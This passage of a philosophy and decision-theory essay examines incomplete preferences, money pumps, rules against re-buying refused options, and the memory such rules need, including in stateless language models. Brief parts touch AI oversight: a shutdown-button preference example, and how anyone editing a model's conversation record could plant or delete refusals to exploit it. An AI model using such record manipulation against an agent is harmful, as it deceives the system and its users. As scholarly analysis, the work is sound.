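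Michael Bratman, whose work helped explain the role of plans in human life, agrees that an intention doesn't create a reason by itself. He also criticized resolute choice. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, traces this criticism to an older complaint about "rule worship", which means following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. McClennen and Laura DeHelian published a reply.

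Bratman's own account of when to keep to a plan includes a "no regrets" condition. Roughly, you should resist the temptation to abandon a plan if you would later be glad you had kept to it and would regret having given in. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, suggests that this condition lets people revise a plan when they learn something new. The condition gives the owner of the album less clear advice. If they take A-, they have no reason to regret the last trade by itself, because they don't prefer the album to A-, but they may still regret the two trades together.

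Ruth Chang's work offers more direct support. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on incommensurable values, she asks whether people can ever be justified in choosing between options they can't compare. In later work, she argues that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, they can commit to one option and so create a new reason in its favour. An owner who commits to the album then has a new reason to keep it. But this supports a narrower rule than Thornley's, because someone can turn down the egg on a whim without committing to anything.

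Chrisoula Andreou defends circular preferences. As Budolfson explains, her example is a person wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but they can never permanently go back. Adjacent settings feel too similar for the person to tell apart confidently, but the highest is excruciating. They prefer each setting, with the extra money, to the one before, but they would also rather be at 0 than at 1,000.

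Andreou thinks these preferences are rational. She adds that people rank broad categories of outcome, such as "fantastic" and "terrible". She thinks rationality forbids choosing from a lower category when a higher one is available. The wearer should therefore stop somewhere in the best category, even though they would prefer to go one step further.

In the dean's loop, this principle would make the candidate stop before they were ruined. But it might let them go round a few times first, because losing $60 doesn't turn a good job offer into a terrible one. Unlike the rejected-option rule, the principle doesn't rely on past refusals. The candidate only has to judge how good their present position is and how good the next would be.

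Budolfson also describes a possible reply from defenders of standard theory. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, so at some setting the next $10,000 will not be worth the extra pain. A rational wearer would prefer to stop there, and their preferences would not form a circle. The wearer may still be unable to find that setting, since they have never lived with so much pain or money.

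### An owner who has forgotten

Suppose two people own albums and have the same preferences as the owner of the egg. Both gave up an egg last year, but one has lost all memory of it. Someone now offers each an egg minus a dollar. If the rejected-option rule is about what people actually refused, it forbids both from accepting. If the forgetful owner accepted, they would break a requirement of rationality without any way of knowing it.

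Cases like this favour time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. Brian Hedden, who defends this view, argues that in judging rationality, the relation between your earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. A stranger's earlier refusal of a better egg is no reason for you to refuse one now, and on Hedden's view, your own earlier refusal is no reason either.

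Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, defends a similar view of choices whose results depend on a claim that is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Her argument draws on an analogy with people torn between incommensurable values, as the owner is when choosing between the egg and the album.

Time-slice rationality still allows a version of the rule. A memory is part of a person's present state of mind, so the rule could instead be "do not take anything worse than what you remember refusing", which forbids the trade only to the owner who remembers the egg. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes a similar strategy in the debate about belief, where people who doubt that rationality imposes requirements across time propose rules about the present that produce the same behaviour over time.

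The sunk-cost objection still applies to this version, because it is unclear why remembering the egg should matter to an owner who can no longer get it. Forgetting is therefore a problem for one way of stating the rule, but the deeper dispute is whether a lost option can be relevant even to someone who remembers it perfectly.

### Refusing two good bets

Adam Elga used a similar argument against imprecise probabilities, such as a belief that the chance of rain is between 10 and 80 per cent. Imagine that Sally has this belief, cares only about money, and values each extra dollar equally. She knows someone will offer her two bets, one after the other, and that her opinion about the rain won't change in between.

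- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she accepts both, she gains $5 whatever the weather. If p is the probability of rain, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. Someone with a precise probability should accept Bet A if p is below 60 per cent and Bet B if p is above 40 per cent, so they will always accept at least one. For Sally, the value of each bet depends on which end of her range she uses:

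| Chance of rain | Bet A alone | Bet B alone | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 80 per cent | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

If Sally considers each bet separately, she may refuse both. She then gets nothing when she could have had a certain $5.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this:

- Sally could use the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent. But if her evidence doesn't support a precise probability, it is strange for it to fix an exact price for every bet.
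- Refusing Bet A could narrow her range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so that she would accept Bet B. But then putting on a raincoat could make someone more confident that it will rain, although they have learned nothing about the weather.
- She could plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A, and then keep to the plan.
- Rationality could forbid the combination of two refusals without forbidding either one. Brian Weatherson defended a principle of this kind called Caprice, the same name that Thornley gave his rule for whole plans.

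Elga objects to the last two proposals by comparing two situations. In one, Sally has refused Bet A and now faces Bet B. In the other, she was never offered Bet A. Sally cares only about money, and accepting or refusing Bet B has the same financial consequences in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one but not the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than "Don't break mirrors!" He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities, much as Gustafsson concludes that they have complete preferences.

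The rejected-option rule would make Sally accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, but only if it counts combinations of choices. By refusing Bet A, she gave up the chance to take both bets and get a certain $5, which is better than nothing. If the rule counts only Bet A, it has no effect, because she has a preferential gap between that bet and nothing.

The simplest reply to Elga is that refusing both bets can be rational. Elga notes that Isaac Levi accepted this consequence, and admits having no further argument against it. Gustafsson also treats missing a certain gain as weaker evidence of irrationality than paying for something you could have kept. He describes an endless series of offers in which each trade brings more money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever a person stops, they could have gained more by making one more trade, so even someone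 with faultless preferences must miss a certain gain. Elga's case has only two bets, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that his premise does not hold in every case.

Other critics give Sally a better decision rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga does not establish his principle about such series.

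One such rule judges each option by its lowest average payoff across the range and picks the option for which this is highest. If Sally has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees her $5, while refusing it could be worth as little as −$5, so she would accept it. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B could be worth as little as −$7.50, so she would refuse that too. She can foresee that accepting Bet A will lead to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so she accepts both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not work against this rule, but notes that the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid learning relevant information. The rule also ranks the options Sally faces, so it does not help someone who wants to leave some options unranked.

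Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that this solution requires Sally to predict her own choices. People with imprecise probabilities often choose on a whim, so Sally may not know what she will do about Bet B. Proposals that rely on plans or on whole series of choices don't need this prediction, but their defenders have to explain which choices belong together.

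Mahtani gives the example of someone who accepts two bets on the weather. The betting slips blow away, the bookmaker cancels the bets, and five minutes later the same person refuses both. This doesn't seem irrational. The rejected-option rule needs a similar limit, because few people would think that every casual refusal should restrict them for life.

Elga's argument adds little independent support for ignoring the past. His claim that the same requirements must apply to Sally in both situations is a version of Decision-Tree Separability, applied to a person who cares only about money. Anyone who rejects that principle for the egg and the album can also reject it for the bets.

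### What is rational and what an agent will do

Gustafsson and Thornley discussed the rule in the comments on Thornley's essay. Gustafsson said that Thornley was giving up Decision-Tree Separability and, with it, consequentialism. He added that the proposal was the Conservative Approach, which he had already criticized.

Thornley replied that Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, whereas he was challenging a prediction about advanced AI. That prediction requires a different premise, namely that options such a system can no longer reach will never affect what it is disposed to choose. Thornley thought this premise easy to doubt, because a system could follow the rule to protect itself. He also suggested that artificial agents might be better than people at remembering their past decisions.

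Gustafsson replied that an agent could remember the egg perfectly and still have no reason to refuse A-, because none of its remaining options is better. He also pointed out that avoiding money pumps can't by itself be the reason to adopt the rule, since an agent can avoid them just as well by having complete preferences.

Thornley was willing to concede that the agent has no reason to refuse A- at that point. His argument needed only that the agent might refuse anyway.

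This concession does not undermine Gustafsson's argument about rationality, but it does not support the prediction that AI systems will complete their preferences. If money pumps give an agent no reason to prefer the rule to complete preferences, they give it no reason for the opposite preference either. The prediction therefore needs another premise, such as that completing their preferences would take fewer resources.

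Decision-Tree Separability also doesn't imply that an agent will drop the rule. An owner with a gap between the album and A- has no reason either to refuse A- or to accept it. An agent has a reason to drop the rule only if it wants what the rule forbids, as the candidate with circular preferences wants the forbidden contract.

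## What the agent must record, and how much memory that takes

Omohundro expected a system to repair its preferences if the repair did not cost too many resources. Following a rule about the past has a cost too, because the agent has to remember things. The rules differ in what they make it record:

| Rule | What the agent must record |
|---|---|
| Strict-improvement rule | Nothing beyond its current holding |
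| Held-item ban | Every item it has given up |
| Completion ban | Every item it has held, and what it has paid since |
| Rejected-option rule | Every option it has turned down, including the price |
| DSM | The outcomes that were acceptable at the start, or the plan it adopted |
| Global-DSM | Every outcome it knew it could have had |

If the owner records how much money they had when they made a trade, the rule can later seem to allow trading back at a loss. Suppose they swap the egg for the album when they have $100, and write down "egg and $100". After payday they have $5,000, and someone offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. The egg and $4,999 is better than the egg and $100, so the rule seems to allow the trade. But if they had kept the egg, they would still have been paid, and would now have the egg and $5,000. The owner should therefore record how much more or less money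 they would have now if they had kept the egg, and adjust the figure whenever they pay for something.

A list of refusals is also not enough when options combine, as Sally's two bets on the weather did. She needs to record the full menu, including the later offers she knew about, rather than just "Bet A". A log of full menus and choices is the largest record, and an agent can use it to work out what it refused.

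An agent that knows the offers in advance can store a plan instead. Without chance events, a plan for ten yes-or-no offers takes ten bits. But plans in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cover every contingency. If a coin toss comes before each of the ten offers, the plan must include an answer for 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 situations. The agent could save this space by working out each answer only when an offer arrives, but under DSM it would still have to remember which outcomes were acceptable at the start.

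### Which refusals the agent can forget

Suppose flats now score from 1 to 10 on size and on location, which gives 100 possible flats. A tenant turns down (5, 1) and later (7, 3). Any flat worse than (5, 1) is also worse than (7, 3), so the tenant can cross (5, 1) off the list.

This works whenever strict preferences are transitive. If r ≻ s and s ≻ x, then r ≻ x, so refusing s rules out nothing that refusing r does not. The agent only has to store its undominated refusals, the options it has turned down that are not strictly worse than another option it turned down. If R is the set of everything refused so far, max(R) is its undominated part, and r is a new refusal, then

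max(R ∪ {r}) = max(max(R) ∪ {r}).

The agent can therefore discard a dominated refusal immediately and will never need it again. Economists call this property path independence. In *A Primer on Economic Choice Automata*, Johnson describes simple machines that choose this way, including some for preferences in which only the strict part is transitive. The order of the offers still affects the tenant's moves, but not which of the flats they have seen are unbeaten.

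The current holding can replace part of the list. If the tenant can always keep their present flat and never refuses an improvement, no flat they have turned down beats the present one. The set of unbeaten flats seen so far then consists of the present flat and the undominated refusals it doesn't beat. If the tenant's preferences are complete, all the flats in that set are equally good, so the present flat is the only record the tenant needs. This works only for things the agent can keep. For example, a buyer who is still renting a room can't tell from the room that they once refused an excellent house.

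With circular preferences, the agent can't drop any refused item from its record. Suppose the candidate in the dean's office has turned down A and C. They prefer C to A, but they must keep A on the record because only A rules out B. In a circle of n items with gaps between all but neighbours, each refusal rules out one item that no other refusal does. The record then takes n bits, one for each item.

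Even an agent whose preferences contain no cycles may have to remember refusing an option after it has refused a better one. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it refuses B and then A, it must still remember refusing B, because only that refusal rules out choosing C.

The shorter list also makes it harder to cancel an old refusal. The buyer who missed the (5, 5) house and later turned down (4, 1) would cross (4, 1) off immediately. If they later decide that missing the first house should no longer count, they need (4, 1) to rule out (3, 1), but they have already deleted it. An agent that may want to cancel old refusals has to keep the full list.

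### How long the list can get

If two flats have the same size score, the one with the better location beats the other. The tenant therefore stores at most one refusal for each size score, and at most 10 in total.

We can count the possible lists by colouring in every refused flat on a 10 by 10 grid, along with every flat worse than a refused one. The edge of the coloured area is a staircase between opposite corners of the grid, with 10 steps across and 10 steps down. Each staircase matches exactly one list, so there are C(20,10) = 184,756 lists. Any one of them fits in 18 bits, while a full log needs 100 bits, one for each flat. On a grid with 1,000 scores for each criterion, the staircase has 2,000 steps, so 2,000 bits can replace a million-bit log.

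A third criterion makes fewer options comparable. With ten possible scores on each of three criteria, there are 1,000 options, and up to 75 of them can be on the list. The options whose scores add up to 16 form one such set of 75. None of these beats another, because a better option would have a higher total. Ten yes-or-no criteria give a similar number of options, 1,024, but the list can contain up to 252.

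Petersen's comparability classes produce a different pattern. Suppose the 100 options are ten kinds of item at ten prices each, and the agent can compare two options only if they are the same kind. It stores the best refused version of each kind, so the list again has at most ten entries. But the entries are independent, and each has 11 possibilities (one of the ten prices, or no refusal yet), so there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible lists. Each extra class adds at most one entry to the list and, by the limit on trammelling in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, guarantees the agent one more free choice.

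The grid does not divide into classes like this, because the best flat, (10, 10), beats every other. If the agent refused it, that one entry would replace the whole list and rule out the other 99 flats.

| Options | Most refusals to store | Bits for the list | Bits for a full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, ten scores each | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| Ten classes of ten | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Three criteria, ten scores each | 75 | 113 | 1,000 |
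| Circle of 100, only neighbours ranked | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Remembering only the recent past

An agent with less memory could follow the held-item ban but remember only the last w items it gave up. In a circle of n items, it has given up n − 1 items by the time someone offers the first one back. If w is less than n − 1, the agent has already forgotten that first item, so it takes it back and the loop never ends. The candidate in the dean's office has to remember two contracts. If they remember only one, they forget A when they give up C, and then buy A back.

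Some computer programs deliberately use a short memory like this. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) describes a method for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. The program starts with any solution and repeatedly makes the best change available, even if the result is worse, so that it doesn't get stuck at a solution no single change can improve. To avoid going straight back, it cannot reverse any of its last t changes. A larger t makes circling less likely but leaves fewer changes to choose from. Glover reports that a stable range of values for t both prevents circling and leads to very good solutions.

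This success does not carry over to trading. The program keeps a copy of the best solution it has found, so going in a circle wastes only time, whereas the egg's owner has to give up the egg to try the album. An exploiter who knows the length of an agent's memory can also look for a longer circle in its preferences, while a route-finding problem doesn't change with the choice of t.

If every change is forbidden, the program lifts as few bans as possible, starting with the oldest. An agent could do the same when the rejected-option rule leaves it with no permitted option, but the oldest ban may be the one that protects it.

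An exploiter doesn't need a circle if the agent follows the rejected-option rule and remembers only its last w refusals. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, the exploiter offers it w worthless trinkets. The agent refuses them all, so the exploiter gives nothing away, and the refusals push the egg out of the agent's memory. The exploiter can then sell the egg back for a dollar more.

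The owner can prevent this by storing only undominated refusals. A trinket is worse than the egg, so it never enters the list. A list with ten places never overflows on the 10 by 10 grid, whatever the landlord offers.

### One saved item

An agent can stop a simple loop by remembering one item, if it changes that item at the right times. *An Improved Monte Carlo Factorization Algorithm* (Brent, 1980) gives a method for finding where a sequence of numbers starts to repeat. Brent first used it on a calculator's random number generator, which repeated far sooner than the 199,017 numbers its makers claimed.

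The method saves the current number at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compares each new number with the saved one. An older method, which Brent attributes to Robert Floyd, would not suit a trader because it runs two copies of the sequence at different speeds, and a trader can't run the market twice.

Suppose the candidate in the dean's office uses Brent's method and refuses any contract that matches the saved one, whatever the fee:

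| Trade | Contract offered | Candidate's response | Saved contract afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Accept | C |
| 2 | B | Accept | B |
| 3 | A | Accept | B |
| 4 | C | Accept | C |
| 5 | B | Accept | C |
| 6 | A | Accept | C |
| 7 | C | Refuse | C |

The dean collects $120, compared with $40 under the full held-item ban. In general, the agent can't notice a circle of n items until it has made p trades, where p is the smallest power of two that is at least n. It then goes round once more and refuses trade p + n, so it completes p + n − 1 trades, which is always fewer than 3n. For a circle of 100 contracts, the agent makes 227 trades and loses $4,540. The full ban would limit the loss to $1,980, but the agent would have to remember up to 99 contracts instead of one.

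Brent's method requires each number in the sequence to determine the next, but the item an agent holds need not determine what an exploiter offers next. If the agent's preferences contain several circles, the exploiter can use a circle that avoids the saved item until the agent saves a different item.

Preferential gaps create a similar weakness, even if the agent refuses anything worse than the saved item. Suppose the agent has gaps between an egg, an album and a painting, and has just saved the egg. The exploiter can move the agent back and forth between the album and the painting, charging a small fee each time. When the agent next saves an item, the exploiter switches to the other two. To prevent this, the agent needs to remember one item of each kind, as it does with comparability classes.

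### A record that sometimes refuses too much

Short memories let bad trades through, whereas a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, can block good ones. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, the agent uses several fixed formulas to turn the item's description into positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an offer, it computes the positions for the new item. If any of those bits is 0, the agent has not recorded the item. If they are all 1, it treats the item as recorded, although other items may have set those bits by chance.

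The agent therefore never misses an item it recorded, but it sometimes refuses a harmless trade. For an error rate ε, the filter needs

log₂(1/ε) / ln 2

bits per item. At 1 per cent, this is about 9.6 bits, however long the item's description is. An agent that has given up 1,000 long contracts can record them all in 1.2 kilobytes.

With a 1 per cent error rate, an agent that considers 100 new items has a 63 per cent chance of wrongly refusing at least one. Offering a refused item again doesn't help, because the formulas give the same positions every time. The error rate also rises as the filter fills up, and reaches about 16 per cent when the filter holds twice as many items as planned.

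The filter suits the held-item ban better than the rejected-option rule. It can show whether the agent has probably given up a particular item, but not whether the agent has refused something better. The agent also can't delete an entry, because other items may share its bits, so it can't erase the record of a mistaken refusal.

A Bloom filter also wastes space when there are few possible items. A plain log with one bit for each of the 100 flats makes no errors, and it takes less space than the filter once the tenant has more than ten flats to record.

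### The least memory a choice rule needs

Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, worked out how much memory different choice rules need. In his model, a person sees options one after another and may choose the current one or go back to an earlier one. All they remember between options is which of a limited number of states they are in. Salant measures a rule's complexity by the smallest number of states needed to carry it out.

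He proves that this number equals the number of histories the person must tell apart while their choice is still open. Two histories count as the same if they lead to the same choice however the list continues. For example, refusing (2, 2) rules out the same flats as refusing both (1, 3) and (3, 1), so two tenants with these histories can be in the same state if they live in the same flat. Some of the 184,756 lists are therefore interchangeable, and 18 bits may be slightly more than the tenant needs.

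With only one memory state, a person can take the first option they find satisfactory, or the last one if none is satisfactory. To choose the best of n options by a complete ranking, they need n − 1 states, because they must remember the best option so far but can stop when they see the top one. For 100 flats, they need 99 states, or 7 bits. A tenant who moves only for strict improvements also needs 99 states.

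Salant counts the current holding as part of memory. A tenant who follows the rejected-option rule has to remember which unbeaten flats they have seen and which of those they live in. On the grid there are 923,780 such combinations, so recording one takes 20 bits.

Salant's first theorem shows that any rule that needs fewer states than a complete ranking can give different results when the same options appear in a different order. A rule that is unaffected by order but does not follow a ranking needs more states than one that follows a ranking. Under the rejected-option rule, the tenant needs more memory than someone with a complete ranking, and the flat they end up in still depends on the order. The extra memory protects the tenant from losses while letting them keep the gaps in their ranking.

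Order effects in simple rules can benefit whoever controls the list. Salant cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981 in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 per cent of the time. Smaller airlines accused American, which ran the booking system, of manipulating the order, and the US government began to regulate how such systems displayed flights.

Salant's second theorem shows how best to use a few states. The person chooses some reference options in advance, remembers only the best one that has appeared so far, and raises their standard each time a better one appears. With two states, a tenant remembers only whether one particular flat has appeared. Before seeing it, they take any flat above a certain standard. Afterwards they take only a flat that meets a higher standard, and if none appears, they choose between the reference flat and the last one on the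 list.

This uses limited memory better than keeping the latest few items does. Salant derives the rule for options that arrive at random, but finds the same kind of rule when the aim is to minimize the largest possible loss, which is closer to what an agent facing an exploiter needs. His result assumes complete preferences, though, so it doesn't show which refusals an agent with gaps in its preferences should remember if it can't remember them all.

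*Complexity and Procedural Choice* reports an experiment that tested this approach. People chose repeatedly between options in a task where the best method required keeping track of several states. Most used simpler, often worse methods. When a computer tracked past events for them, they switched to the best method, even though it was the most complex. This suggests that their main difficulty was keeping the record rather than using it.

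### Replacing the record with a fixed set of weights

To apply the rejected-option rule, an agent has to store its preferences as well as its refusals. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers three outcomes: one where someone presses a shutdown button, and two where nobody does, one of which has more coins. If an agent prefers more coins but has a gap between the first outcome and the other two, its preferences are consistent with five complete rankings. Wentworth replied that the agent did not need to store them all.

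Two rankings are enough. One ranks the button being pressed highest, and the other ranks it lowest. The agent prefers one outcome to another only if both rankings agree. Two rankings are also enough for the flats. One ranks them by size and breaks ties by location, and the other ranks them by location and breaks ties by size.

A tenant who stored only one ranking would need no list of refusals. Suppose they give size a fixed weight of 0.6 and location a fixed weight of 0.4. The flat (10, 1) then scores 6.4 and (1, 10) scores 4.6, so the tenant prefers the first. Their preferences are complete apart from ties, which they treat as indifference, so they need to record only their present flat.

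The weights are the shortest useful record. As the weight on size rises from 0 to 1, the ranking of the 100 flats changes at only 55 points, so there are 56 possible rankings without ties. Storing one takes 6 bits, compared with 18 for the list of refusals. With 1,000 scores for each criterion, a ranking takes 20 bits and the list takes about 2,000. The tenant also never has to update the weights, while the list can change after every refusal.

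Fixed weights eliminate the gaps in the tenant's preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences strongly incomplete when an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. The tenant prefers (10, 2) to (10, 1) and has no preference between (1, 10) and either of them. A single utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give (1, 10) the same number as each of the others, and their numbers differ. Fixed weights therefore add preferences the tenant didn't have, so trammelling is complete before the tenant has received any offers.

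This differs from storing a plan. Petersen's mule may go to the water on its next trip, but an agent with fixed weights chooses the same way every time, except in a tie.

The agent can't recover its freedom by changing its weights now and then. An owner whose weights favour the album today and the egg tomorrow could trade the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to get the egg back. To change weights safely, the owner would again have to remember what they had turned down.

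For an agent with two criteria, saving memory is a weak reason to complete its preferences, since even the 2,000-bit list is only 250 bytes. The saving can be much larger with many criteria. With 20 yes-or-no criteria, there can be 184,756 undominated refusals to list, but an agent that completes its preferences needs only 20 weights. The list can't contain more options than the agent has turned down, though, so an agent that has refused 50 offers of one option each stores at most 50 entries.

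## Whether a model with no memory can follow the rule

The rejected-option rule often needs only a short list of refusals, but some agents store nothing after they answer an offer. If such an agent sees only its present options, it can't follow the rule in every case.

### Two histories that end in the same choice

As with the tenant choosing between (4, 1) and (1, 4), an earlier refusal can change which option the rule allows. Suppose two people who own neither item must each choose between the egg minus a dollar (A-) and the album (B). The rule requires the first person to take B because they earlier turned down the egg (A), and the second to take A- because they earlier turned down the album plus a dollar (B+).

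Neither refusal was a mistake, because each person could still get something they did not rank below what they refused.

An agent with no memory sees the same two options in both cases, so it must choose in the same way. If it always takes A-, it breaks the rule in the first case, and if it always takes B, it breaks the rule in the second. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that takes A- with probability p breaks the rule with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, and at least one of these is 50 per cent or more. DSM requires the same choices as this rule in both cases, so an agent with no memory can't follow DSM either.

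The proof requires a choice between two things the agent doesn't already have. If an agent can always keep what it has and its preferences are transitive, it can obey the rejected-option rule without a record by accepting only strict improvements. But it then also refuses trades that the rule allows, such as giving up the album for A- when it never had the chance to keep the egg.

An agent with a perfect memory is in the same position if it obeys Decision-Tree Separability, because what it remembers never affects its choices.

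### When a memoryless agent can be led in a circle

Suppose an agent's answer depends only on the item it holds and the item on offer, and each trade costs a small fixed fee. We can draw an arrow from one item to another whenever the agent would trade the first for the second.

If some of the arrows, which are the trades the agent accepts, form a circle, an exploiter can offer those items in order and bring the agent back to where it started. The agent remembers nothing, so the exploiter can repeat this until the agent runs out of money. If no arrows form a circle, the agent can never get back an item it has given up, so with n items it makes at most n − 1 trades.

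When there is no circle, we can also put the items in order. At least one item has no arrow leading to it. We put that item at the bottom of a list, remove it and its arrows, and repeat with the rest. Every trade the agent accepts then takes the agent to an item higher on the list, so a safe memoryless agent trades as if it had a ranking.

The ranking accounts for the trades the agent accepts, but not for all the trades it refuses. If an owner won't swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg, the ranking could put either one higher. The owner can keep the gap between them only by refusing both trades.

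A memoryless agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference can be exploited. An exploiter offers the album for the egg until the agent accepts, then offers the egg minus a dollar for the album until it accepts again. Each trade takes two offers on average, so the exploiter earns a dollar for every four offers.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah stated a similar result with prices in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. Let P(h, x) be the amount the agent would pay to swap h for x, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose that the prices around any circle of swaps never add up to more than zero. Then, for any three items x, y and z,

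if P(x, y) > 0 and P(y, z) > 0, then P(z, x) < 0.

Otherwise, the agent would pay for the first two swaps and then make the third, either for free or by paying again, which would be a money pump.

The same condition gives each item a value in money. Choose any starting item, and let u(x) be the largest total the agent would pay along any chain of swaps from that item to x. This total has a limit, because going round a circle never increases it. Adding a swap from h to x to the best chain that ends at h gives a chain that ends at x, so

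P(h, x) ≤ u(x) − u(h).

The agent therefore never pays more for a swap than the difference in value.

Shah pointed out that the theorem assumes the agent does not change over time, since P depends only on the two items. A candidate who follows the held-item ban does not meet this assumption, because they will pay $20 to swap contract B for contract A if they have never held A, but not if they have given A up. P(B, A) would therefore need two values.

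Shah also noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because P gives a price for every swap. The completeness is weak, because the prices in the two directions don't have to cancel. Someone might demand $5 to swap the egg for the album and another $5 to swap back. This person can't be pumped and behaves much like Bewley's ticket holder, who neither buys nor sells between two prices. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out circles and does not show that a safe agent must maximize expected utility.

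### What an agent gives up by doing without memory

An agent without memory can stay safe by settling every gap with a fixed tie-break. If it always favours the album, it will never give it up for the egg minus a dollar. It avoids the problem of the two histories because it would never turn down B+ and then take A-. But it also can't choose the egg over the album.

The tie-break must be consistent with the agent's strict preferences, or it can create a cycle that those preferences don't contain. Suppose a tenant scores flats on size and location and settles ties by the alphabetical order of the street names. The flats score (4, 1) on Ash Road, (1, 5) on Birch Road and (5, 1) on Cedar Road. The tenant swaps Cedar for Birch and then Birch for Ash because of the alphabet. They then swap Ash for Cedar because that flat is larger and equally well placed.

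The other way is to refuse the first trade across any gap, as the strict-improvement rule requires. This keeps the gaps but misses gains that take two trades, as in the single-sweetening case. It also doesn't determine which option the agent should pick when it must choose between two new things.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an online essay from 2024, helps explain this drawback. It is about an agent whose action depends only on the time and the current state of the world, and about which values for the final state would make that agent's actions optimal. If the agent stays in state X when it could move to Y, X must be at least as good as Y. If it also stays in Y when it could move to X, the two must be equally good. So if an agent never moves even though it could reach every state, all final states must have the same value. Such an agent can't be money-pumped, but its behaviour doesn't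 show that it wants anything in particular.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps the egg when offered the album, and keeps the album when offered the egg plus a dollar (A+). Its choices make sense only if the egg is at least as good as the album and the album is at least as good as A+, so it is acting as if the extra dollar had no value.

### In what sense language models are stateless

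A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, divided into words or parts of words called tokens, and gives probabilities for the next token. Training sets the function's parameters, called weights, and answering a question normally leaves them unchanged. If two requests contain the same text, the model gives the same probabilities for both, whatever it wrote in between.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the service is stateless by default, so they have to send the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI's guide likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless".

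Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. Anthropic is still testing this feature, and a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI can keep one for much longer. This memory is part of the service around the model, because the stored text still has to go back into the model each time, and OpenAI charges for the earlier tokens again.

Suppose a shopping program calls a language model separately for each offer and tells it only what the customer owns and what is for sale. The model is a memoryless agent, and if the trades it accepts form a cycle, an exploiter can lead it around that cycle. If the program also sends the earlier offers and answers, different histories give the model different inputs. It can then give different answers with the same weights, so the proof no longer applies.

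### Keeping the record outside the model

The program could send only the undominated refusals instead of the whole conversation, or save them in a file that the model can open. The file helps only if the model opens it before answering, because its contents are not part of the input until then.

An ordinary program could even apply the rule. It would keep the list, query the model for which of two options it prefers, and block any trade for an option worse than one already refused. The whole system would then follow the rule, although the model would remain stateless.

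Anyone who can edit the record can change which choices the rule allows the agent. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the model's earlier replies themselves. They could delete the refusal of the egg and then sell the egg back to the agent for a dollar more. They could also insert a false refusal of B+, so that the rule forbids the album.

Sometimes the world already contains a record of the past. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as something an agent can observe only if it observed another particular thing earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded down knows that they have seen that page unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from that history and still predict the next observation equally well.

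The researchers also trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 adjustable numbers for each action earned more reward than an agent that saw no path and had 64. The visible path replaced some of the computation that a larger agent would otherwise have had to do internally.

A receipt can do the same for a trader. If the owner of the album has a receipt for an egg, they know that they once owned the egg and what they paid for it. This is most of what the held-item ban and the completion ban require. The rejected-option rule is harder to follow with receipts, because people rarely get one for something they refused. Someone who turns down a free egg and keeps their album may have no record of the offer unless it came in writing.

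A bank balance is a cruder record. In *Money is memory*, Kocherlakota (1996) compared economies that use money with ones where people know the full trading history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. He proved that this kind of memory allows any distribution of goods that money allows, while the reverse is only sometimes true. He concluded that money is equivalent to a primitive form of memory.

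An agent could use its balance to limit its losses without storing anything else. If it has $100 and refuses every paid trade that would leave it with less than $80, an exploiter can take at most $20. But the balance doesn't show why the money has gone, so the agent would refuse good trades after an expensive but sensible purchase. It could also be exploited again after payday.

### Finding an old refusal in the input

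Once the record is in the input, the model still has to find the relevant refusal. How it does so depends on its architecture, which is how its calculations are arranged.

Most language models are Transformers, whose main component is attention. An attention layer stores two lists of numbers for each token: a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. For each new token, the layer calculates a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. An offer of an egg can therefore match a refusal of an egg thousands of tokens earlier. But the memory needed to store the keys and values grows with every token.

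Linear attention replaces this growing store with a table of numbers, S, whose size is fixed. In its simplest form, each token adds its key k multiplied by its value v, and a query q reads the result:

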